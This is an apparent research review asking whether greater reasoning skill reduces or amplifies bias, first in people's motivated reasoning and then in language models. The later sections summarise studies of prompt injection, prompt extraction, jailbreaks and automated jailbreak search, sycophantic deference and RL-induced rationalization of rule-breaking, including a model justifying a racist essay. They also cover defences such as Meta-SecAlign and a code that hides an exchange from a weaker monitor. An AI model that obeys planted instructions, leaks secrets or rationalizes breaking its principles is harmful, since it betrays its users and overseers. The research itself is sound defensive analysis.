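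More numerate participants showed more bias about quotas, which supports Kahan, but less bias about refugees, which contradicts him. Each topic had only one correct answer, so the researchers could not check whether the same groups did better when the data favoured their side. That makes it harder to tell political bias from other differences between the groups, though a third table, about skin lotion, provided some comparison.

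They also tested whether the bias depends on having time to think by limiting half the participants to 45 seconds per table. Hurrying people should reduce the partisan gap if they need careful thought to talk themselves out of unwelcome evidence, and increase it if the gap comes from quick, emotional reactions. The time limit did neither, even though participants under time pressure typically took 32 seconds and the others 56.

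Lind interprets her refugee experiment as suggesting that motivated reasoning is an intuitive process rather than a conscious effort to make information fit one's view of the world (Linköping University, 2019). Strömbäck reports that more numerate people were less biased in that experiment. If Lind is right, these studies mostly measure a failure to think carefully, as when people miss the 5p answer to the bat-and-ball problem, and have little to do with clever self-deception.

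An earlier experiment also supports Kahan's view. He found that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more inclined to accept or reject evidence according to their politics. The evidence participants judged contained no numbers, so the failures to replicate the table experiment do not directly refute this finding.

Surveys also find that educated and scientifically literate Americans are more divided by party than other Americans on some questions, including climate change. This is consistent with amplification but doesn't establish it, because able people may instead know more about what their own side thinks, or read more of what it publishes. People who reason equally well can grow further apart if they rely on different sources.

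### Expectations without loyalty

Suppose a shopper expects her groceries to cost about £40. If the till says £90, she checks the receipt. She probably also checks if it says £4, although she would be delighted to pay so little. If it says £43, she pays, and may miss a £3 mistake. She looks for errors when the total is far from what she expected, and what she wants need not play any part.

The same habit could produce Kahan's results. Someone who believes that gun bans reduce crime may look at the table, get the quick impression that a ban increased crime, and be surprised enough to check. If she is numerate, checking will lead her to compare the proportions. When the quick impression matches what she expected, she has no particular reason to check. A group of people with this habit would show both a partisan gap and amplification, even if none of them cared what their friends thought.

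In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand point out that studies of this kind often fail to separate people's political identity from the factual beliefs they already hold. Democrats and Republicans differ both in their loyalties and in what they think gun laws do. Assigning people at random to different tables does not separate these two causes, because each participant brings both to the experiment. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), the same researchers compared how people changed their political beliefs with a Bayesian benchmark, a rule from probability theory for how far evidence should move someone who starts with a given degree of confidence. According to a summary by Strömbäck and her co-authors, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test came closer to this unbiased benchmark.

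Kahan's experiment contains a hint that expectations matter. A participant with average politics and average numeracy was 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the gun ban had increased crime than when the data showed that it had reduced crime. Kahan and his co-authors had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected the ban to fail. Group loyalty is a poor explanation for the difference, since it appears in people with no strong partisan leaning.

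But expectations do not seem to fully explain the effect of political identity. When Stagnaro's team took people's prior beliefs about each topic into account, the effect fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points. Neither effect grew with numeracy. A short survey question cannot capture everything a person believes about gun control or taxes, so some of the remaining 8.1 points may still come from expectations the study did not measure. Even so, the result favours some role for loyalty or wishful thinking.

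An expectation can mislead any system that has learned something about the world, including a machine, but identity-protective cognition requires a social position to protect.

### Making the right answer easier to see

If people fall back on their existing beliefs because a table is hard to read, a clearer table should reduce the bias. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with about 1,000 British residents in each. For the political table, participants judged whether support for Islamic extremism had gone up or down in German towns that had relaxed the rules on Muslim prayer rooms, compared with other towns. The researchers compared people who scored high and low on right-wing authoritarianism, a questionnaire scale that covers conservative and traditional attitudes as well as authoritarian ones. Everyone saw the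 same table twice, with help the second time.

In the first experiment, the help was a paragraph that worked through the calculation and gave the resulting percentages. Accuracy across the political and skin-cream problems combined rose from 53% to 63%, but the political bias shrank only slightly. The researchers suspect that many participants did not read the paragraph properly.

The second experiment included the percentages in the table, next to the raw numbers. At first, people high in authoritarianism had been right 64% of the time when the correct answer was that extremism had increased, and 31% of the time when it was that extremism had decreased. With the percentages in the table, they were right 64% and 62% of the time, so the gap fell from 33 points to 2. Among people low in authoritarianism, who leaned the other way, the gap fell from 19 points to 13.

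These estimates are rough, since each of the four groups had only about 40 people, and any of the gaps could easily be off by 20 points. No control group saw the table twice without help, so some of the improvement could have come from a second try. Repetition probably doesn't explain the smaller bias, though, because participants in the first experiment also had a second try and remained nearly as biased.

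An American experiment by Baker and co-authors is harder to reconcile with this explanation. According to Gustafsson and colleagues, the researchers made some tables easier by choosing numbers with a more obvious difference. People solved the easier tables more often but stayed almost as biased. Gustafsson's team replies that participants still had to realise they needed proportions and then calculate them.

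That reply is only partly convincing. In the easy example they reproduce, the top row has 20 cases against 10 and the bottom row has 15 against 15. No one needs to work out a percentage to see that the top row did better. If people still gave the politically welcome answer to tables like that, difficulty cannot be the only cause. Some of them may have answered from what they believed about the world instead of what the table showed.

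Neither Baker's team nor Gustafsson's found amplification. But in both of Gustafsson's experiments, political content reduced skilled people's accuracy. In the first, highly numerate participants were right 88.5% of the time about skin cream and 68.3% of the time about prayer rooms. In the second, the figures were 85.4% and 75.4%. Less numerate participants did about equally badly on both topics. Political content seems to have made skilled people less careful in general, without making them lean further towards their own side.

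### What is left of the second premise

There is only weak evidence that people who reason more skilfully are more biased in general. It consists mainly of one imprecise result, which the largest and most representative independent test did not reproduce, and a few supporting findings on particular topics. Those findings may reflect something real about gender quotas or climate change, or they may have arisen by chance, as some would if many researchers looked for a small or non-existent effect.

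There is better evidence for the more modest finding that skill does not remove political bias. In Stagnaro's data, numerate people were more accurate overall, but the political slant of the answer affected them as much as everyone else. This supports the first premise. Someone spreading a false claim could still gain by making it flattering to the audience's side, even if the audience was good with numbers, though such an audience would make fewer mistakes to begin with.

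None of this rules out rationalization by skilled people, because the table experiments do not measure it well. Participants chose between two answers, usually in about a minute, and the calculation had a definite result. In a real dispute, a clever person can spend years questioning who funded a study, proposing other explanations or demanding stronger evidence than they would ask of a source they agreed with. A closer test would ask people of differing ability to defend a false belief against good objections, and measure how often each of them gave it up. Until researchers have run such tests on a large scale, it is plausible that ability does harm through rationalization, but these experiments have not shown it.

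## Whether reasoning protects language models or helps them rationalize

The experiments with tables recorded people's answers but not the reasoning behind them. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can read it and make it longer or shorter without changing the model. Researchers can therefore test more directly whether reasoning makes a model harder to mislead or better at defending a mistake.

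Written reasoning is a series of intermediate steps, like the working in a maths exam. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the steps can change the answer. Developers train some models, called reasoning models, to write thousands of tokens of working, and many companies hide most of it from users. Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses to reason before it answers.

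Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a supplier's email, and the email contains an instruction to forward the user's bank details. If the model can reason before it acts, it may note that the instruction came from the email and not from the user, and carry on with the summary. Here the model uses reasoning to check a suspect input against its rules. But it could also use reasoning to justify the attacker's request, by writing that the supplier probably needs the details to issue a refund, that the user would want a refund, and that forwarding the details is therefore helpful.

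### More time to check an input

Wojciech Zaremba and other researchers at OpenAI measured the first effect in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much the models reasoned. They had not trained either model to resist these attacks. In the simplest experiments, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore everything between two markers. The attacker could put any text between the markers and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply the right answer by seven.

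Stronger attacks worked more often, but at any given strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they hid instructions in web pages that the model had to read.

They also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. On average, the attackers needed 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest, so the improvement was not steady. When the researchers tried the successful attacks again at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

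This is good evidence for the optimists, because extra reasoning made these models harder to exploit. It also makes models better at mathematics and many other tasks, so it is a general gain in capability rather than a targeted defence.

The benefit of longer reasoning depended on having a clear rule to check against. When Zaremba's team used requests for harmful information instead of maths problems, an attacking program usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned, often by rewording the request to remove any sign of bad intent. The researchers argue that the model's policy may have allowed its answers to these milder requests, even though the grader counted them as harmful. They compare the model to a judge, who may apply a law better with more time to think but cannot close the law's loopholes. If so, the model was not exploited, because it did not act against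 its instructions, but someone who wanted the information may still have got some of it.

Extra reasoning did not always protect the model on the maths problems either. When the attacker wanted the answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, worked more often with a little more, and failed again with a lot. The researchers think the model had too little computation at the lowest levels to follow the attacker's pattern.

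The researchers also found that attacks succeeded more often when the model reasoned for much longer than it usually did at the same setting. They suspect that the model was stuck in unproductive loops. Long reasoning could also be a symptom of an effective attack, if the attacks that confuse a model most also make it reason longest.

### When others can see the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 smaller models that anyone can download. They controlled how long each model reasoned by cutting it off at a set number of tokens and prompting it to continue if it stopped early. When they raised that number from 100 to 16,000, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. Its resistance to prompt extraction, in which an attacker tries to get a model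 to reveal confidential instructions or a password, rose from about 60% to 80%.

Longer reasoning made little difference to harmful requests. Another model, Qwen3-8B, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning limit. Wu and colleagues suggest, much as OpenAI does, that this is because the prompt in the first two tests told the model exactly what to guard against, whereas it is often unclear whether a request is harmful.

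These results cover only the final answer. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the forbidden material appeared anywhere in the reasoning, which some developers let users see. Small risks add up over a long text, as they do over repeated attacks. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing such material, the chance that it appeared somewhere would be about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. In real models the risk varies from token to token, but the measured results went in the same direction. By this stricter measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20%, and its robustness to prompt extraction fell by about 60 percentage points. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training.)

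How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues worry less about prompt injection, because an attacker who hides instructions in a document usually cares about the model's final output. But an attacker who wants a password can read it in the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning only partly helps. In a public competition, people got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

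Hiding the reasoning also does not help if the model can act while it is still reasoning. Wu and colleagues told models that they could call outside software while reasoning, and measured how often injected text led to an unsafe call. One model's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 tokens to 8,000. The calls were simulated, so the result only suggests what could happen to models with real tools.

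A model can write down a password in its visible reasoning while correctly deciding not to reveal it, so the losses from visible reasoning are not evidence of rationalization. Longer reasoning creates more chances for such a leak, even when it improves the decision.

### What the model notices in the first place

Reasoning can only check what a model has understood. OpenAI's researchers had less success with images that an attacker had subtly altered. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that these images fooled the model 46% of the time, and still did so 39% of the time with the most reasoning shown.

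McDonald and colleagues propose that extra reasoning helps more when a model's training has prepared it for inputs like the attacker's. They compared three related models that read images and had received little or no, moderate, or heavy adversarial training. Each had to describe a picture while ignoring the text in it, and the attacker altered the picture to force a particular reply. An explicit warning to ignore the text made the heavily trained model much harder to attack. It made almost no difference to the moderately trained model, and the model with the least adversarial training did worse with the warning.

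They then tested a larger reasoning model, InternVL 3.5. Extra reasoning added little robustness until they adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images. In one example, the picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The original model wrote that there was no snout and gave the wrong answer. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning.

Most of the benefit of reasoning against attacks of this kind therefore depends on a targeted defence, as the argument from human evidence would predict. But a model can usually read an instruction hidden in a web page, and OpenAI's tests suggest that reasoning protects against many attacks that use such instructions, even without special training.

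### Following a wrong hint

To look for rationalization, researchers can give a model a problem with a wrong answer as a hint and see whether the model reasons its way to that answer. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) reports such an experiment in an appendix, using the 100 longest problems from a collection of school maths questions. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, never followed the wrong hint. GPT-5.1 followed it on eight problems, even though it solved 76% of the problems and GPT-3.5 solved only 43%.

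Chang's explanation is that GPT-3.5 was not capable enough to connect a calculation plausibly to a wrong number. If this is right, the rationalization mechanism in the argument's second premise exists in machines, and capability makes it stronger.

One comparison on 100 problems is very weak evidence for that. Chang ran each model once, and although chance alone would rarely produce a difference of eight, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 percentage points. The two models also differ in much more than capability, including how OpenAI trained them to treat users' suggestions, so even an exact result could not establish a trend.

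Chang did not test this explanation, for instance by comparing models that could justify the hinted number with models that could not. A model can also repeat a number it has been given without justifying it, so being bad at rationalizing cannot fully explain why GPT-3.5 never gave the hinted answer.

On a larger and easier set of 500 problems, the weaker models followed wrong hints more often:

| | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
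|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 54.5% |

GPT-5.1 followed 11.4% of the hints on this set, but with a different prompt, so that figure is harder to compare. Chang contrasts GPT-3.5's rate of zero on the hard problems with 24–32% on the easier ones, but the 24–32% comes from tests in which a second model checked GPT-3.5's work and could send it back. Under another version of the checking procedure, the rate was zero. Without any checking, GPT-3.5 followed most of the hints.

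Both models in the table followed more hints when they reasoned first, which looks like rationalization. But the increase was 19 points for GPT-3.5 and only 10.5 for the more capable GPT-4o. If reasoning led these models to rationalize wrong answers, it did so more for the weaker one, whereas Chang's explanation predicts the opposite.

### Going along with the user

A model can also follow a hint because it defers to the user. An employee may put the boss's figure in a report knowing it is wrong, without needing to construct an argument for it. Chang describes similar cases in which a model correctly disputed the user's claim in its written reasoning but adopted the claim in its final answer.

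How much a model defers to users depends partly on its training. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which can reward agreeing with the user. A new version of a model could therefore be more or less deferential than the last without reasoning any better or worse.

In the main experiments, Chang tested this on 304 problems about cause and effect. After the model judged an argument valid or flawed, the user replied that the answer might be inaccurate and asked it to think again. The user gave no reason, and said this whether the answer was right or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75% of its correct answers, GPT-4-Turbo 38%, GPT-3.5 21% and GPT-5.2 13%.

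These rates do not follow capability in any simple way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 97% to 27%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 62% to 87% because it also changed all its wrong answers, which made them right since there were only two possible answers. The newest model, GPT-5.2, kept most of its correct answers, but five models from two companies are too few to tell whether that was due to its ability or its training.

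Written reasoning may also fail to reflect how a model reached its answer. A model might settle on the hinted number at once, then write a calculation that leads to it without mentioning the hint. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. It can look exactly like reasoning that led the model to a wrong answer, even though it came after the decision and had no effect on it. Reading the eight wrong answers from GPT-5.1 would therefore not be enough to tell whether reasoning had caused them.

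### Motives that come from training

Howe and Carroll (2025) distinguish unfaithful reasoning from motivated reasoning in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. A model could accurately record a biased line of thought, which would make its reasoning both faithful and motivated.

Researchers produced motivated reasoning with reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many responses and learns to repeat those that score well. They rewarded Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, for complying with harmful requests. In other runs, they rewarded it for consistently recommending one kind of option, such as a small payoff now over a larger one later. They then gave the trained model a list of principles that required the opposite behavior and told it to reason through them before answering.

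As training went on, the model kept to the principles less often, and its reasoning increasingly twisted them to fit what it had learned to do. In one case, it justified writing a racist essay on the grounds that the essay would anger people and so help combat racism.

Howe and Carroll used another model to grade how motivated the reasoning was, on a scale from 1 to 5. One of them also graded a sample of 50 responses by hand, and 46 of those grades were within a point of the model's. They also used a small model to check for violations, and it sometimes approved an answer after reading the reasoning, even though it had caught the violation when it read the answer alone.

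Part of the effect may come from Howe and Carroll's instructions. In most of the tasks, they told the model to give its view of the right response before considering the principles, which encourages it to defend a choice it has already made. When they told it simply to follow the principles, it did so more often. Its reasoning still usually became more motivated with training, though the increase was less smooth.

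In Kahan's account, people reason towards what their group believes because they could otherwise lose friends and reputation. This model had neither to lose, but its rewards were enough to produce something similar. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the wrong hints that models can rationalize.

Howe and Carroll's work is weaker evidence that rationalizing makes language models easier to exploit. Training taught the model to break the principles, and its justifications may have accompanied that behaviour without causing it. Testing the same trained model without reasoning would help show whether they did. Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment once, on a single small model, so they could not tell whether a more capable model would rationalize more. They doubt that a leading company would train a model entirely on bad examples, and they leave open what effect a small share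 of bad examples would have.

### Models with a political side

Political experiments on language models most closely resemble the human studies. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of those human studies with ten models. In one of the original studies, Americans read about an energy law and which party supported it. Those who expected to have to justify their party loyalty moved closer to their party's position.

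The models did not reproduce the human results. Pate and colleagues correlated the models' average opinions with people's across the versions of each study, and found no strong positive correlation for any model. But the models often declined to give an opinion, so 18 of the 40 comparisons between a model and a study could not be made. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered too rarely to be included in any of the four studies.

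Unsurprisingly, asking a model without a party to justify its party loyalty has little effect. Researchers can give a model a party by telling it to answer as a particular sort of person, or persona. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models answering as a neutral social media user generally did not endorse messages that used persuasion techniques. When the models answered as someone on the left or right, their endorsements became more polarized, especially for messages that used those techniques.

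One comparison suggests that personas have a larger effect on bigger models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave personas to several freely available models and measured their political positions with a questionnaire. The personas shifted every model's answers, and the larger models moved across a wider range of positions.

This resembles amplification, the finding that more numerate people show a larger partisan gap, but the questionnaire measured the models' opinions, not how they interpreted evidence. A larger model may simply be better at following an instruction to play a character, which does not require self-deception. An attacker who can choose the model's role might still be able to use that skill against it.

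## How better understanding can let an attack in

A fraudulent email written in Finnish is harmless to someone who reads only English. Likewise, a language model cannot follow an instruction it cannot read. The second premise of the argument from human evidence relies partly on this need for comprehension, which, unlike rationalization, involves no motive or self-deception. If comprehension matters much, some attacks will start to work only when models become good enough to understand them.

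### Intake and yielding

William McGuire, an American social psychologist, built this idea into a model of persuasion in the late 1960s. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) count it among the milestones of persuasion research. The model has two steps. The first is reception, or intake, which Chaiken (1980) describes as attention and comprehension. The second is yielding to what one has taken in. In the simplest version, a person's chance of being influenced is the product of the two:

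influence = chance of taking the message in × chance of yielding to it once taken in

Greater ability can raise one of these two chances and lower the other. A cleverer person is more likely to follow a complicated sales pitch, but may also be more likely to notice what is wrong with it. The invented figures below show what could happen when three people of different ability hear the same pitch.

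| | Low ability | Medium ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking it in | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Yielding, if it falls with ability | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Resulting influence | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Yielding, if it stays the same | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resulting influence | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

If yielding falls steeply as understanding grows, the person in the middle is the easiest to influence, because the least able person usually misses the point of the pitch and the most able usually sees through it. If yielding stays the same, the most able person is the easiest to influence. So the effect of ability depends on whether yielding falls, and how fast. In this example, yielding would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.28 to cancel out the rise in intake from 0.5 to 0.9.

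Greater ability can help people understand a message only if some of them would otherwise miss it. Nearly everyone understands "send me your password", so a cleverer person is no more vulnerable to that request.

Rhodes and Wood (1992) pooled earlier studies to test the model in *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem, which is the hump in the table's first case. Later accounts of the review commonly report no such hump for intelligence, and say that more intelligent people were harder to influence. In McGuire's terms, their yielding fell faster than their intake rose. This is evidence against the second premise for ordinary persuasion, and it suggests that ability gives people some protection.

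The model can fit almost any result unless researchers measure intake separately, because the product of two unknown numbers can rise, fall or form a hump. Attack success rates for language models are ambiguous in the same way, since a low rate may mean that the language model recognized the attack or that it did not understand what the attacker wanted.

### Planted instructions and undefended models

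Prompt injection fits McGuire's two steps well, because a model has to understand the planted instruction and then yield to it. Yielding may not fall as models improve, because developers train models to follow instructions, and a model that follows them more reliably may do so wherever they appear.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, looked for this pattern in three of Meta's freely available Llama models. From worst to best at following instructions, these were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). The researchers had given none of them special training against planted instructions. An attack counted as successful if the model followed the planted instructions, for example by using a tool its user had not asked it to use. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark in the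 comparison.

Chen and colleagues call this a proxy study. They could not afford to train models of different sizes in exactly the same way, so they assumed that Meta had trained its models similarly. This assumption is weakest for the two 70B models. They are the same size, so the newer one presumably follows instructions better because Meta trained it differently. If that training also made it more vulnerable, the cause was practice at following instructions rather than size.

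The same researchers tested two undefended models from the Chinese company Alibaba on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to do tasks such as adjusting a rent payment after reading a landlord's notice. Qwen3 4B carried out the attacker's task in 3.4% of tests, and the newer Qwen3.6 27B did so in 26.7%. The smaller model also completed only 43.3% of its ordinary tasks, against 89.7% for the larger one, and a model that often fails at its user's tasks will fail at many of an attacker's too. But the larger model was about eight times as likely to carry out the attack and only about twice as likely to complete an ordinary task, so competence seems to explain only part of the gap. The two models come from different generations, so other changes in training could explain the rest.

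An attack can also fail after an AI model starts following it. On a benchmark of web browsing tasks, planted instructions diverted the undefended Llama 3.3 70B in 17 of 84 tests, but it finished the attacker's task in only two of them. McGuire later expanded his model of persuasion to twelve steps, which include remembering a message and acting on it. Similarly, an AI model that was just as easy to divert but better at finishing tasks would be more useful to an attacker.

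### Planted text in search results

Search engines can use a language model to rank their results, so a web page's owner has a reason to plant text that tells the model to rank the page first. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on models of many sizes in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*. They first let each model choose between documents, then added text to one it had rejected and asked again. The attack success rate was the share of valid answers in which the model switched to the altered document.

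They used two kinds of text. One directly ordered the model to choose the document, while the other redefined what made a document relevant. The second kind worked at very different rates depending on the model's size, as these results for a choice between two documents show:

| Model family | Size (billions of parameters) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 4% |
| | 4 | 38% |
| | 12 | 92% |
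| | 27 | 71% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 | 75% |
| | 1.7 | 3% |
| | 8 | 8% |
| | 14 | 98% |
| | 32 | 95% |

Yin and colleagues report that, across all their settings, attacks on Google's Gemma 3 models almost always succeeded more often as model size increased. The pattern was much less regular for the Qwen 3 models. When there were two documents to choose from, the direct order worked about 90% of the time or more on every Qwen 3 model, and most often on the smallest. On the Gemma 3 models, its success rate rose with size, from 16% to 61%, 96% and 99%.

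The Gemma 3 results mostly fit McGuire's model, assuming the smallest models often failed to understand planted text that the larger ones understood. The Qwen 3 results fit less well. The models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters obeyed the direct order but rarely followed the new definition, perhaps because a definition is harder to grasp and apply. But the smallest Qwen 3 model followed it far more often than either.

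The results also show that a low success rate can be misleading. Yin and colleagues had the models rank full sets of search results, and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it placed the most relevant documents in the top ten. Ordinary keyword search scored 0.51. The smallest Gemma 3 model scored 0.23, and planted text made almost no difference to it, mainly because the model was already too poor at ranking to be useful.

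Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.69 without an attack, the same as the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Planted text lowered Llama's score by 0.41 on average but did not lower Flan-T5-XL's. So a model can understand documents well enough to rank them and still ignore instructions inside them.

Yin and colleagues think this may be due to Flan-T5's design, in which one part of the network reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. But even without an attack, Flan-T5 could not produce a properly formatted ranked list when asked. It may ignore planted instructions partly because it follows a narrower range of instructions.

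### Size against training

The pattern is less clear in *Readable Before Actionable*, where Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave six models ordinary tasks, replaced the harmless data with an attacker's text, and counted how often the models did what the attacker wanted. For five Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the attack success rates were 32.1%, 37.5%, 37.1%, 47.0% and 42.5%.

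The drop at the end is weak evidence that the largest model was safer. With at most 480 prompts per model, chance could easily produce a gap of 4.5 points. Yu and colleagues also had to compress the 14-billion-parameter model to fit it on their hardware, which may have changed how it behaved.

The sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, was nearly the same size as the Qwen model with the 47.0% rate. Both did every ordinary task correctly, but attacks succeeded on Llama only 27.1% of the time. This 20-point gap is larger than the spread across all five Qwen sizes. Yu and colleagues conclude that size alone does not explain vulnerability, and suggest that differences in training or in how the models format conversations may be responsible.

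### Training a model not to yield

Meta-SecAlign, Chen and colleagues' training method, is evidence that a defence does not have to make these models less capable, as it might have to if understanding were what made them vulnerable.

The method starts by labelling everything a model reads as either trusted or untrusted. The researchers then take a request with some accompanying data, such as the name of a dish for which the user wants a recipe, and plant an unrelated request in the data. They record how the original model replies to the user's request when the data is clean, which becomes the good reply. Its reply to the planted request becomes the bad one. Training makes the good reply more likely than the bad one by reducing this quantity, called a loss:

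loss = −log σ(β × (G − B))

G is the logarithm of how many times more likely the good reply has become since training began, and B is the same figure for the bad reply. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the researchers set to 0.1. The loss falls as G rises above B, so the model learns to answer its user and ignore the planted request.

This lowered attack success in all three Llama models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%, while its score on MMLU-Pro's exam-style questions barely changed, from 67.7% to 67.6%. In McGuire's terms, the researchers sharply reduced yielding with no sign of reduced intake.

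Chen and colleagues could also have achieved a low attack success rate by breaking the model. An earlier method, SecAlign, always put the planted request at the end of the data. When they trained Llama 3.3 70B that way, it learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. Often this was the user's real request, and the model replied with nothing. It fell for none of the attacks but completed only 15.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. Putting about half the planted requests at the beginning of the data fixed this, and the model then completed 84.5% of the tasks.

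The defence worked less well against a stronger attacker. Chen and colleagues gave a program full access to a model's parameters and had it search for extra text that would make the model follow a planted instruction. They counted an attack as successful if the reply began with the word the attacker wanted.

| | Undefended | With Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 47.1% |

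The more capable model was easier to exploit both before and after training, and the defence helped it less. The comparison covers only one pair of models, trained with different settings, so it does not establish that capability makes defences weaker. Howe and colleagues found the opposite for adversarial training of classifiers. But the comparison does show that a developer cannot assume a defence that protects a small model well will protect a larger one equally well.

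### When safety training covers less than a model can do

The attacks so far have used plain instructions, which most models can read. Comprehension should matter more for jailbreaks that put a request in a form only some models understand. Wei and co-authors (2023) argued that such jailbreaks can succeed because of "mismatched generalization", which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* as safety training generalizing less widely than a model's capabilities.

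A model learns most of its abilities from an enormous range of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. Suppose a developer trains two models to refuse harmful requests in ordinary English, and an attacker then writes a request in an unusual encoding. The weaker model cannot decode it and gives a useless answer. The stronger model can decode it, but its refusal training may never have covered anything similar. If so, its extra skill has created a weakness that the training did not remove. A similar mismatch can arise between two systems, as in AISI's example of an attacker and a model conversing in a code that a weaker monitoring program cannot read.

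Long inputs can create the same problem. A model that can make use of hundreds of pages lets an attacker use far more text than one that loses track after a few, and its developer may have tested refusals mainly in short conversations. Stronger models are generally better at learning a task from a few examples in the input. For instance, a user may show a model three correctly completed invoices and ask it to complete a fourth. An attacker can exploit the same skill by supplying examples of the behaviour they want, which will have less effect on a model that learns poorly from examples.

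Comprehension can also make a successful jailbreak more useful. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% in the weakest Claude model they tested, but by only 7.7% in the strongest.

This kind of mismatch comes from how developers have trained a model, and they can reduce it by training refusals on more kinds of input. Safety training can also generalize beyond its examples. Chen and colleagues trained their models only on general requests with simple planted instructions, but the models also became much better at resisting attacks while using tools or browsing the web. The training generalized less well to the program that searched for the most effective text. Developers therefore have to test how far a defence extends, and a more capable model has more kinds of input to test.

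### Understanding as protection

Better understanding can also help a model recognize an attack. In OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, attacks usually worked less often when the model reasoned for longer, which suggests that models can use their understanding this way.

Following instructions is also only one part of capability. An office worker who obeys every note left on their desk is not more capable than a colleague who first asks who wrote it. Chen and colleagues ranked the Llama models by how well they follow instructions, so their result is weak evidence of what would happen if models became equally good at judging whose instructions they should follow.

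In a test of something close to this, they asked models to reword sentences that contained commands, without carrying out the commands. The undefended Llama 3.3 70B reworded them correctly 19.8% of the time, and the defended version 78.9% of the time. The more secure model was also better at this ordinary task, but it gained that skill from training aimed at planted instructions, not from a general increase in capability.

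A model may even contain the information it needs to recognize an attack and still fall for it. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the internal state of Qwen 2.5 7B whether a command in the input was an instruction to follow or data to process. Given one example of each, the classifier would rate the real instruction as more instruction-like about 92% of the time, even when quotation marks and other surface cues were misleading. The same model followed 47.0% of the planted instructions in the scan.

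The researchers then adjusted the model's internal state along the direction that separated instructions from data while it worked on simulated office tasks. The attack success rate hardly changed, going from 34.6% to 33.8%. When they instead used a direction that separated earlier runs where the model fell for an attack from runs where it resisted, the rate fell to 21.2%. For this model, at least, telling instructions from data and acting on the difference seem to be partly separate skills, and improving the first may do little for the second.

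## Whether an attacker must be more capable than its target

Most of the experiments with planted text kept the attack fixed and varied the target model. Real attackers improve too, and many now use AI models. Perhaps a model's capability protects it only against less capable attackers. If so, a new model would be hard to exploit at first but would become easier to exploit as attackers got better models.

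### Capability, knowledge and tries

An attacker may rely on general capability, knowledge of a particular weakness, or many tries. Suppose three fraudsters want money from companies. Alice, who is very capable, talks to an accountant for an hour and adapts her story to each answer. Bob is less capable, but a former employee has told him that one company pays invoices under £500 without checking them, so he sends it one for £480. Carol has neither advantage, so she sends the same crude invoice to 10,000 companies and waits for a few to pay.

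Con artists mostly work like Bob. They reuse tricks they know work on many people, so they don't need to be cleverer than each victim. Automated search is more like Carol. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes a program that keeps adjusting a piece of text attached to a harmful request until the target complies. The program cannot hold a conversation or answer an exam question. It was tested on 40 freely available models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and got most of them to comply in fewer than 30 rounds, including models at the top of that range. But it chose each change using the target model's internal calculations, which outsiders cannot see when a company keeps the model on its own servers.

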